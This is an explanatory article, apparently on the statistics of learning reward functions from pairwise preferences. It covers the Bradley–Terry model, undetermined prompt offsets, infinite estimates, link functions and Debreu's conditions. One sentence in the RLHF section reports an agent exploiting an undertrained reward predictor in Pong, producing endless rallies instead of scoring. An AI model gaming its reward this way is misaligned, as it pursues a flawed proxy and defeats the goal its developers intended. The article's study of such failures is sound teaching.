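# What preference comparisons can and cannot reveal about a reward function

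## What does it mean to learn from comparisons instead of scores?

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training AI systems by trial and error, relies on this rule to score what the system tries, then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A designer can write down the rule for an arcade game, but nobody knows how to write one for a helpful answer or a kind tone, so developers estimate it from people's judgements. Usually, people judge which of two answers is better without giving either a number. How much of a reward function these judgements can recover depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what one assumes about the people who make them.

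### One prompt, two kinds of label

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer, from another model, names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because political positions change.

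A judge could label this pair in two ways. With scalar labels, the judge gives each answer a score, say from 0 to 4. Suppose one judge gives Zuma 0 and Ramaphosa 4. A sterner judge, who dislikes the padding, gives 0 and 2. A more generous judge, who thinks naming a former president deserves some credit, gives 1 and 4. With a preference comparison, the judge sees both answers and picks the better one, and here all three judges pick Ramaphosa.

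Comparisons avoid disagreements over scores, but they also lose whatever information the scores carried. Nobody can tell from the choice alone whether the winning answer was good or merely better than a wrong one. If the second model had answered "Nelson Mandela", with a graceful paragraph about Mandela's life, a judge who had to choose would still have picked a winner, and the dataset entry would have had the same form.

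Some formats fall between comparisons and scores. Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes graded comparisons that run from "A much better" to "B much better", some with a neutral middle option. But according to Lambert, nearly everyone reduces these to "chosen" and "rejected" before training and keeps any ratings separately.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

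Two arguments for comparisons are often conflated. The first is that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Liu and colleagues point out that safety, politeness and creativity are hard to capture in a single correct response, and that people can often compare two candidates more easily than write an ideal answer. This is a good reason to collect judgements instead of written answers, but it doesn't favour comparisons over ratings, since a person who rates an answer doesn't have to write one either.

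The case against ratings is that people use numbers inconsistently. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, states that pairwise comparison is meant to handle inconsistent reward values. Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, a first-person essay, offers a plausible explanation for the inconsistency. In its imagined example, an action is hard to rate in isolation because the rating depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. A comparison gives the rater one of the alternatives they would otherwise have to imagine.

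In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought learning from comparisons to large neural networks, training agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip, called it a tie, or declined to compare. They typically took three to five seconds to answer. With 700 answers per task, the robot agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

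"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks and on new behaviours such as a backflip. A second reason came from an experiment that fitted the reward predictor directly to the true total reward of each clip, supplied by a program called an oracle. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting these scores. The paper attributes this to the size of the rewards, which varies so much that the scores are hard to fit. On Atari, where each reward had been reduced to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

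The first reason comes from the team's experience with its raters, and the second from a measurement that used an oracle instead of people. The oracle never contradicted itself, yet comparisons still did better than scores on the robots, so part of their advantage comes from the fitting rather than from human vagueness. Christiano and colleagues also remark that they could not have reduced the robot rewards to their signs, because the relative sizes of the rewards, which a single comparison does not record, matter to learning.

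### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons to shape a model's behaviour. For language models, developers usually begin by training the model to imitate answers that people wrote. The process then has three steps.

First, the developers collect comparisons. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks the best one. The judge may be a person or, to save money, another language model. Each entry in the dataset holds a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

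Next they fit a reward model, a network that estimates the reward function. They commonly take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and put in one that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. They then adjust the network so that preferred answers score above rejected ones, by making this quantity small on average:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

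In the last step they train the language model to score highly on the reward model. A penalty holds it near its starting point, so that it cannot drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. With $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

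where the expectation runs over prompts and the model's own answers, KL measures how far the two models' answer probabilities have moved apart, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI's InstructGPT is the landmark example of this recipe. A later variant, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the comparisons themselves, under the same assumption about how scores produce choices.

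The three steps can run at the same time. Christiano and colleagues ran them this way, sending the judges new clips as the agent improved. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, the predictor captured only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited what the predictor missed. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

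The handover from the second step to the third matters most for later sections. Training uses a score for each individual answer, but the judges only chose between pairs of answers. The reward model produced the scores from those choices.

### Where comparisons are still in use

Many tasks no longer need a learned reward model. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program scores the output by checking a mathematical answer against the known one or running tests on a piece of code. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to train large reasoning models after their initial pretraining. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible.

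Liu and colleagues count helpfulness, safety, tone and style among the tasks that no program can settle, and regard RLHF as still necessary for tasks that are subjective or depend on context. They note that even where a checker exists, it captures only a narrow part of quality; a correct proof can be unreadable. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing reliance on RLHF as growing because so many realistic language tasks lack a reliable checker.

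A checker's verdict is a score with a fixed meaning, so a failed attempt gets 0 however bad the other attempts were. If every attempt fails, they all get 0, but judges who compare the same attempts will still pick winners. Developers can also turn verdicts into comparisons, and Lambert gives the example of pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. The ordinary training loss then uses only the fact that the correct solution beat the incorrect one.

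### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a reward model takes an assumption about how scores lead to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. In words, the probability that a judge picks A over B depends only on A's score minus B's score, and the logistic function $\sigma$ converts that difference into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

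If the two scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The judge in this model sometimes picks the lower-scoring answer, and does so more often when the scores are close.

The idea of using noise in people's judgments to measure things is much older than machine learning. In the 1927 psychology paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone considered people who compare specimens of handwriting, lifted weights or shades of grey. An observer's impression of a specimen fluctuates, so the observer sometimes reverses a verdict. Thurstone used the proportion of verdicts each way to place the specimens on a scale. In the simplest version, every specimen's impression fluctuates equally and independently, following a bell curve. If observers then prefer one specimen to another 84% of the time, the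 two are about 1.4 units apart, where the unit is the standard deviation of the fluctuation. Thurstone also observed that the origin of the scale is arbitrary, and suggested setting one specimen to zero.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the logistic version to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who devised it at the end of the 1920s to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959, Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice, which is why some authors write "Bradley–Terry–Luce". The logistic version and Thurstone's bell-curve version usually give very similar fits.

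Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains that tasting has no natural measuring scale and that tasters tire, so it helps to give them only two samples at a time. In one example, tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. They preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 trials, or 80%. Bradley worked with strengths, which are the exponentials of the scores, so a version's chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The fitted strengths for versions 1 to 4 were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. With these strengths, version 2's chance of beating version 1 is 0.519/(0.519 + 0.108), or 83%, close to the observed 80%.

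No taster compared version 3 with version 4, but the model can still predict a 62% chance that a taster would prefer version 3, because tasters compared both with versions 1 and 2. Much of the model's appeal is that a few comparisons yield a score for every item and a forecast for every pair, though the forecasts are only as good as the assumption behind them. Bradley required the four strengths to add up to one, but doubling them all would change none of the probabilities.

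Christiano and colleagues applied the formula to reinforcement learning, using a clip's summed reward as its score. They likened the result to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. They also included a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes one more change for language models. Bradley fitted a separate number for each of four products, whereas a reward model computes its score from the text of the prompt and the answer, so it can score answers that no judge has seen.

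### What "identifiable" means

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Fang and colleagues formally define the Bradley–Terry model as identifiable if no two different sets of scores give the same choice probabilities on all the pairs being compared. If two different sets do give the same probabilities, we can't tell which is correct, however many choices we observe.

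This problem differs from having too little data, which collecting more comparisons can fix. Suppose two answers have true scores that differ by 1, the Bradley–Terry model holds, and the judgements are independent. The estimate of the gap will typically be off by about 0.2 after 100 comparisons and by about 0.02 after 10,000.

Comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the scores, however many are collected. Scores of 3 and 2 imply a 73% chance that the first answer is preferred, and so do scores of 103 and 102. Similarly, a surveyor who measures only the differences in height between points on a hillside cannot work out their height above sea level, however precise the instruments. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues (2017) shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero.

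Statisticians usually deal with this by adding a rule, such as requiring all scores to sum to zero. Fang and colleagues explain that if chains of comparisons link all the items, such a rule leaves only one set of scores for each set of choice probabilities. The software then returns definite scores, but their zero point is a convention, so a score of −1 doesn't mean that an answer is bad.

A reward function ranks outcomes, sets the size of the gaps between them, and sets an overall level, which we need to judge whether an outcome is good enough. Which of these features do preference comparisons determine?

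## Why does adding a constant to the scores leave the data unchanged?

The proof that comparisons cannot determine the level of the scores takes one line of algebra. To fit the Bradley–Terry model, statisticians look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The probability of those choices, as a function of the scores, is called the likelihood. Suppose judges chose item $i$ over item $j$ a total of $W_{ij}$ times, each time independently. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, write the logarithm of the likelihood as

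$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i \neq j} W_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Each score appears only inside a difference. If we add a constant $c$ to every score, each difference becomes $(r_i + c) - (r_j + c)$, which is still $r_i - r_j$, so the sum doesn't change. The same is true of any model in which the chance of winning depends only on a difference in scores, whether or not the curve is logistic.

Three answers A, B and C to one prompt have scores 2, 1 and 0. The model gives A a 73.1% chance of beating B, B a 73.1% chance of beating C, and A an 88.1% chance of beating C. If judges compare each pair 100 times and the favourites win 73, 73 and 88 times, the log-likelihood is −153.3. Adding 100 to every score changes neither the three chances nor the log-likelihood. More comparisons would not change this, because $c$ cancels in every term of the log-likelihood.

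Adding the same constant to every score is the only change that leaves the choice probabilities the same, provided that the comparisons link all the items. Because the logistic function always rises, each choice probability $P$ corresponds to a single gap between two scores, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. For example, a probability of 73.1% corresponds to a gap of 1. Once we choose a value for one score, we can find all the others by adding up gaps.

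Wu and colleagues prove the same point from the curvature of the log-likelihood. If we move the scores in some direction $x$, changing each $r_i$ in proportion to $x_i$, the second derivative is

$$-\sum_{i<j} V_{ij}\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)\, \sigma(r_j - r_i)\, (x_i - x_j)^2$$

where $V_{ij}$ is the number of times judges compared $i$ with $j$. No term is positive, so the total is zero only if $x_i = x_j$ for every compared pair. If the comparisons link all the items, this means moving every score by the same amount. The log-likelihood therefore curves downwards in every direction except one, where it is perfectly flat.

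Liu, Fang and Lu (2021), in *Lagrangian Inference for Ranking Problems*, therefore treat a set of scores and all its shifted copies as a single object. They also point out that the usual formula for error bars doesn't work here. It inverts the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine each parameter, and this matrix has no inverse because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the likelihood.

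### One constant for each connected part

We can picture the condition about linked items with a comparison graph, which has a point for each item and a line between any two items that judges compared. The graph is connected if we can travel along the lines from any item to any other.

Suppose we add two answers, D and E, which judges compare only with each other, and D wins 73.1% of the time. D's score must be 1 above E's, but the two scores could be 1 and 0, or 501 and 500, while A, B and C stay at 2, 1 and 0. The graph has two separate parts, each with its own free constant. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) states that we need one extra condition per connected part to determine the scores.

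A single line between the parts removes one of the constants. If judges also compare B with D often enough to establish their choice rate, that rate determines the gap between B and D, and therefore the differences among all five scores.

### Why every prompt has its own offset

Reward-model datasets are almost entirely made of separate parts. Each item is an answer to a particular prompt, and judges compare answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so no line ever joins two prompts. Let $c(x)$ be any number that depends on the prompt $x$ but not on the answer. Adding it to the scores changes nothing in the training loss:

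$$-\log \sigma\Big(\big[r(x, y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x, y_l) + c(x)\big]\Big) = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same short proof. The constant $c(x)$ is the prompt offset, and we can choose it separately for every prompt.

Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 3 and the Zuma answer 0, and gives two birthday poems written for another prompt 1 and 0. Adding 50 to the scores of both answers about the president does not change the loss, although the wrong answer now scores 50 and the better poem scores 1. A dataset of 10,000 prompts with two answers each has 20,000 scores. The comparisons constrain only the 10,000 gaps between answers to the same prompt, which leaves 10,000 offsets, one per prompt, undetermined.

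Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the data unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Papers often understate this freedom. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), for example, says that the score is determined up to a constant shift, which is true for one prompt but not across a dataset. A prompt can also have more than one free constant. If it has four answers and judges compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth, each pair's scores can be shifted by a separate constant.

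A ranking of whole chatbots has only one free constant, as long as the comparisons connect all the models. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modelling with a chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of two competing models. In their example, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 each on average. The arena scores the models themselves, so votes on different prompts still link the same 130 items.

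Connected parts may be joined by very few lines, which makes the gaps hard to estimate. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a "connectivity degree". For two candidate score functions, they divide the disagreement on the training pairs by the disagreement among answers to the same prompt in the test data. The connectivity degree is the lowest value this ratio can take. If it is low, two quite different score functions could look nearly alike on the training pairs.

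Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of these, UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP, the dataset with the highest connectivity, ranked 78.4% of test pairs correctly, compared with 74.0% for HH-RLHF, whose connectivity was less than a quarter as high. The model trained on UltraFeedback did best, at 82.2%, although that dataset's connectivity was lower than SHP's. They attribute this to UltraFeedback's larger score gaps, but the model also had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. Since the measure covers only disagreement within prompts, a dataset can do well on it while the offset for every prompt remains undetermined.

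### Ratings do penalise a wrong level

When a model is trained on scalar labels instead, adding a constant to its scores changes the loss. The usual loss for ratings is the squared error, $(r(x,y) - s)^2$, where $s$ is the rating. If a judge rates two answers 4 and 0 and the model predicts the same scores, the squared error is zero. If the model predicts 104 and 100, the squared error is 10,000 for each answer. The Bradley–Terry loss on the same pair is 0.018 in both cases, because the gap is 4 in both.

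If a model's errors on $n$ ratings average zero, adding $c$ to all its predictions raises the total squared error by $nc^2$, so only one overall level fits the ratings best. That level depends on how strictly the judges happened to rate, and a stricter panel would produce a lower one.

### Zero is a convention

Wu and colleagues describe two common rules for choosing among the equally good sets of scores: make the scores sum to zero, or fix one item, the reference, at zero. Bradley's rule, that the strengths add up to one, is a third and gives yet another level. For answers A, B and C, the rules produce these scores:

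| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores sum to zero | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C is the reference | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A is the reference | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Strengths sum to one | −0.41 | −1.41 | −2.41 |

In every row, A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C. Only the signs and the overall level of the scores change, for reasons unrelated to the answers.

An item's score can even change when nobody has changed their mind about it. Suppose we require the scores to sum to zero, and answers A, B and C score 1, 0 and −1. Judges then compare a fourth answer with these and find it 3 points worse than C. To keep the sum at zero, the scores become 2, 1, 0 and −3, so adding a bad answer has raised A's score from 1 to 2.

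The rule also affects how certain the scores look. In March 2020, statisticians at Carnegie Mellon University asked their department about its favourite online activities during the pandemic, and 52 people made 750 comparisons among 21 activities. The software used the first activity in the file, "Virtual Meeting", as the reference, although only 8 comparisons involved it. This fixed Virtual Meeting's score at exactly 0 with no uncertainty, while every other activity had a very wide error bar. When Wu and colleagues made the scores sum to zero instead, Virtual Meeting had a wide error bar and most of the others had narrow ones.

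The sum-to-zero rule provably gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores, and it is recommended for that reason. The recommendation is about how to report uncertainty, so it isn't evidence that an average activity is worth zero.

A rule can fix the level of the scores only if adding the same nonzero constant to every score would violate it. Requiring A and B to have equal scores doesn't fix the level, because they would still be equal after the addition. It would also wrongly set the gap between them to zero.

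### Features that drop out

The simplest reward model computes each score as a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer, $r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k f_k(x,y)$. The gap between two answers is then

$$r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) = \sum_k w_k \big(f_k(x, y_1) - f_k(x, y_2)\big)$$

Sun and colleagues explain that fitting this model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features, an approach that goes back to Springall in 1973. If a feature has the same value for both options in every comparison, its difference is always zero, so the data carry no information about its weight.

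Suppose a score is a weighted sum of three features: the answer's length in hundreds of words, whether it cites a source (1 or 0), and whether the prompt is medical (1 or 0). Judges compare a 300-word answer that cites a source with a 100-word answer that doesn't, both written for the same medical prompt. The scores differ by $2w_1 + w_2 + 0 \cdot w_3$, so the weight on medical prompts, $w_3$, could be 0 or 50 without changing the difference. Every feature of the prompt alone cancels in this way, and so does any feature of the answers that never varies within a pair, such as language if both answers are always in English.

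A feature that varies between answers may still be impossible to separate from another. If answers with sources were always 200 words longer than the answers they were compared with, comparisons would determine only the sum $2w_1 + w_2$. Features that combine the prompt with the answer can still differ between two answers to the same prompt. "The prompt is medical and the answer cites a source" differs between the two answers above, so comparisons can show that sources matter more for medical questions, but not whether answers to medical questions are better overall.

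### Where a neural network's offset comes from

A trained reward model still outputs a definite number for any answer to any prompt. The likelihood is the same for every choice of prompt offsets, so something else must determine the trained model's offsets.

The offset depends partly on the network's starting weights. The final layer often includes a bias, a number added to every output. The bias cancels from every gap between scores, so training on comparisons doesn't change it, and it keeps its starting value unless another part of the training procedure changes it. Two training runs with different starting weights can therefore produce the same gaps but different offsets.

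The architecture matters because the network uses the same weights for all prompts. Suppose the score is simply 0.5 times the answer's length in hundreds of words. A 200-word answer then gets 1 whether it is a poem or a piece of code. This model has no free constant for each prompt, but only because its designer assumed that length is worth the same everywhere and that nothing else counts. Adding a different constant for each prompt would fit the comparisons equally well, so they can never refute the part of the assumption that fixes each prompt's score level. Using a large network involves the same kind of assumption, but it is much more flexible and harder to write down.

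Regularisation, a penalty that favours small or simple solutions, also selects an offset. If each answer has its own score and the penalty is the sum of squared scores, the offset that minimises the penalty makes the scores average zero within each group of answers linked by comparisons. Two answers to a prompt then get scores of $+a$ and $-a$, as if every prompt's answers were equally good on average. In a neural network, the penalty usually applies to the weights, and its effect on the offsets has no such simple description.

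*ResponseRank*, a paper on learning the strength of preferences (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of judges who compare poems only with poems and code only with code. The model will still score both, but comparing a poem's score with a program's is "not grounded". Sun and colleagues' theory of neural reward models is consistent with this, because their bound limits the error in the difference between two rewards but not in the level of either.

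### When estimates run to infinity

Fitting can also fail when the judges all agree, which is a separate problem from offsets. Suppose judges prefer A to B in all ten comparisons. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model gives this result a probability of 4%. A lead of 3 raises the probability to 62%, and a lead of 10 raises it to 99.95%. A bigger lead always fits better, so no finite lead fits best. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, say that such missing estimates are the usual reason fitting software reaches its iteration limit.

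The same thing happens when one group of items wins every comparison against the rest. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) repeats Lester Ford's 1957 argument that doubling the strength of every item in the winning group must raise the likelihood. Every further doubling raises it again.

Ford proved that a unique, finite best fit exists if and only if, however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Zermelo had derived a similar result in 1929. Equivalently, if we replace each line in the comparison graph with arrows from winners to losers, the graph must be strongly connected, meaning that we can follow the arrows from any item to any other. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each, the condition holds and the best fit gives all three the same score. Without C's win over A, the graph is still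 connected if we ignore the arrows' directions, but there is no finite best fit because widening the gaps between the scores always improves the fit.

Butler and Whelan use these arrows to sort pairs of items. If paths run both ways between two items, the estimated chance that one beats the other lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a path runs only one way, the estimate is 0 or 1. If there is no path either way, any probability fits equally well. This last case can arise even in a connected graph. For example, if A and C have each beaten B and there are no other results, both have infinite leads over B, and we can't tell from the data which of them is better.

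More comparisons fix this problem. If A's true lead over B is 3, A has a 62% chance of winning ten comparisons in a row, but less than a 1% chance of winning a hundred. Sooner or later B wins one, and the estimate becomes finite. But more comparisons don't determine the constant that we can add to all the scores.

Reward-model datasets have both problems. Sun and colleagues note that developers typically have only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ answers, so each answer appears in one comparison. Every connected part consists of a winner and a loser, and none is strongly connected. If each answer had its own free score, fitting would widen every gap without limit. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, neural networks help keep the gaps finite by regularising the fit.

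Fang and colleagues mention a more explicit remedy, which is to penalize large scores or, in Bayesian terms, to put a prior on them. This guarantees a single finite solution whatever the judges chose. Because the penalty also selects a level, the two problems are easy to confuse. More comparisons gradually outweigh the penalty's effect on the gaps between scores, but never its effect on the level, because adding a constant to every score leaves the likelihood unchanged however many comparisons there are.

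## When do comparisons reveal the size of a difference, and when only the order?

In the Bradley–Terry model, each gap between two scores corresponds to a different choice probability, so we can recover the gaps from the probabilities. Adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can recover the scores only up to that constant. If the labeller's choices follow some other rule, or contain no randomness, we may learn much less.

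### A labeller who never errs

Suppose a labeller always picks the better of two outcomes, and prefers A to B and B to C. Scores of 1.5, 1 and 0 fit these choices perfectly, and so do scores of 1,000, 1 and 0. Any other scores in the same order fit equally well, so the choices reveal only the order. Asking again doesn't help, because the labeller would repeat the same choices.

A system that can simply choose the outcome it wants needs to know only the order of the outcomes, but a system that can't be sure what will happen also needs to know the size of the differences between them. Say a coding agent has found a bug. Outcome A is a working repair, B is a clear report of the bug with the code left alone, and C is a broken program. The agent can write the report, which guarantees B, or attempt a repair that has an even chance of ending in A or C. If the scores for A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0,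 the attempt is worth 1.5 on average and the report is worth 1. If the scores are 1.5, 1 and 0, the attempt is worth only 0.75. An agent that maximises expected reward would attempt the repair in the first case and write the report in the second, even though the labeller chooses A over B and B over C in both.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what various kinds of data determine about a reward function. Most of these leave some ambiguity but still determine which behaviour is best in a fixed environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they reveal only the order, which isn't enough to determine the best behaviour when chance affects the outcome.

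### Asking about gambles

A labeller who never errs can still reveal the size of the gaps if we ask about gambles. Offer a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, and vary $p$ until the labeller is indifferent. If the labeller judges a gamble by its average score, then at that point

$$p\,r(A) + (1-p)\,r(C) = r(B), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{r(B) - r(C)}{r(A) - r(C)}$$

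With scores of 3, 1 and 0, the labeller is indifferent at $p = 1/3$. With scores of 1.5, 1 and 0, the labeller is indifferent at $p = 2/3$, so one question with $p$ between these values distinguishes the two cases. A constant added to every score cancels in both differences, and a positive number multiplying every score cancels in the ratio. Choices between gambles therefore determine the scores up to an added constant and a positive scale factor.

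John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the general result in 1947. Such scores exist for anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions: the person can compare any two gambles, the preferences don't run in circles, small changes in probability don't cause sudden jumps in value, and mixing the same third option into two gambles doesn't reverse the preference between them. Real people often break the last condition. The economist Gérard Debreu later showed that 50-50 gambles are enough if the outcomes vary continuously. With only three outcomes, comparing B with a 50-50 gamble between A and C shows whether B's score is above or below the midpoint between theirs, but not how far.

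### When mistakes are informative

Mistakes can also reveal the gaps between scores. Suppose the labeller sometimes picks the worse outcome, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. If the scores are 3, 1 and 0, the labeller picks A over B 88.1% of the time. If they are 1.5, 1 and 0, the rate is only 62.2%. A few hundred comparisons are enough to tell these two cases apart, without any questions about gambles.

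An erratic labeller can therefore tell us more than a perfect one. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons with logistic noise leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward function than unlimited comparisons without noise. They stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If a labeller instead errs 10% of the time on every pair, whatever the gap in scores, A beats B 90% of the time under both sets of scores, so the mistakes reveal nothing beyond the order.

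Very rare mistakes don't help much either. If the labeller picks A over B 99.9% of the time, we expect them to pick B once in 1,000 comparisons, and there is a 37% chance that they never do. In that case, we could only say that the gap in reward is large.

### The same choices under different curves

Turning a choice rate into a gap requires a link function, the curve that converts a difference in scores into a probability of being chosen. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes the general model as

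$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = F(r_i - r_j)$$

where $F$ rises from 0 to 1 and is symmetric, so that a gap of zero gives 50%. The logistic curve gives the Bradley–Terry model and the normal, or bell-curve, version gives Thurstone's. If we know $F$, we can run it backwards to get the gap from the rate.

The answer depends on which curve we use. The table below gives each gap as a multiple of the gap that produces a choice rate of 73.1%. The last column uses the Cauchy curve, which describes a labeller who still makes occasional mistakes when the gap is very large.

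| Choice rate | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 88.1% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 95.3% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 | 359 |

The logistic and normal curves usually fit data about equally well because they nearly agree on moderate preferences, but they disagree about strong ones. Suppose the labeller picks A over B 99.9% of the time and B over C 73.1% of the time. The coding agent can write the report, which gives B, or risk a repair with a 15% chance of A and an 85% chance of C. Under the logistic curve, the repair is worth attempting if the chance of A is above 12.6%, so the agent should attempt it. Under the normal curve, the chance has to be above 16.6%, so the agent should write the report.

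Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, tested what happens when the assumed curve is wrong. He simulated choices with a blend of two logistic curves, shifted in opposite directions by an amount $s$. With $s = 0$ the blend is an ordinary logistic curve. With $s = 1.5$ it is almost flat in the middle, so a difference of 0.5 produces a choice rate of 51%, while 1.5 produces 75% and 2.5 produces 99%. Kallus trained small networks on 1,000 comparisons each and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Direct preference optimization, which assumes the logistic curve, did well at $s = 0$ but earned less reward as $s$ grew. The best of Kallus's methods, which estimates the curve along with the scores, did better at every value of $s$. The test somewhat favours that method, because the simulated choices all followed a single curve, as the method assumes.

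### How far can we test the curve?

With two outcomes, any of these curves can fit any choice rate. Three outcomes allow a test, because the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. If A beats B and B beats C 73.1% of the time each, the logistic curve implies that A beats C 88.1% of the time, the normal curve 89.1% and the Cauchy curve 83.7%. Ruling out the Cauchy curve would take a few hundred comparisons. Telling the logistic curve from the normal one would take around 4,000 comparisons of A with C, plus enough comparisons of the other two pairs to measure their rates precisely.

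We can run this test on survey counts that Cattelan reports. The Vienna University of Economics asked 303 students where they would rather spend a semester abroad, offering six universities two at a time. If we split the "no preference" answers evenly, London beat Paris 65.7% of the time and Paris beat Stockholm 71.9% of the time. From these rates, the logistic curve predicts that London should beat Stockholm 83.1% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 83.8%. The students chose London 85.6% of the time, which is closer to the normal prediction. With Milan in place of Stockholm, the logistic prediction is closer. The logistic curve predicts 77.8% for London over Milan, the normal curve predicts 78.2%, and the students chose London 77.2% of the time. With 303 answers, each observed rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the survey is consistent with both curves.

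The test can expose a bad model, though. Suppose A and B are the same answer except that B has a misspelt word. People would pick A over B perhaps 99.9% of the time, which the logistic curve would convert to a gap of 6.9. But A and B might each beat an unrelated answer C about 73% of the time. If A scored 6.9 above B, and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C more than 99.9% of the time. People choose A over B so consistently because the answers are otherwise identical, and no curve that depends only on the difference in scores can allow for this.

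The curve is also hardest to test when preferences are strong. Suppose A beats B 99.9% of the time and B beats C 73.1% of the time. The logistic curve then implies that C beats A once in about 2,700 comparisons, and the normal curve implies once in about 9,500. Relative to the gap between B and C, the gap between A and B is more than a third larger under the logistic curve than under the normal curve, but we would need tens of thousands of comparisons to find out which curve is right.

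### Debreu's conditions

If the set of outcomes is rich enough, we don't have to assume a curve at all. In 1958 Debreu gave three conditions under which choice rates alone produce a cardinal scale:

1. For any two options, the rates at which each beats the other add up to one.
2. If A beats B at least as often as C beats D, then A beats C at least as often as B beats D.
3. If A beats B less often than some rate $q$, and beats D more often than $q$, there is an option that A beats at exactly the rate $q$.

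If larger gaps produce higher choice rates, the second condition follows because $r_A - r_B \geq r_C - r_D$ can be rearranged to $r_A - r_C \geq r_B - r_D$. Debreu proved the converse, that if all three conditions hold, we can give every option a score such that a higher choice rate always goes with a larger difference in scores. These scores are unique except that we can add the same constant to all of them or multiply them all by the same positive number.

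The third condition lets us measure gaps in reward. We start from a poor answer, find one that beats it 60% of the time, then find one that beats the second answer 60% of the time, and so on. Equal rates mean equal gaps, so these answers are evenly spaced, and we can measure any gap by counting the steps it covers. A smaller rate, such as 51%, makes the steps finer. We can then find the curve by checking how often an answer beats one two, three or ten steps below it.

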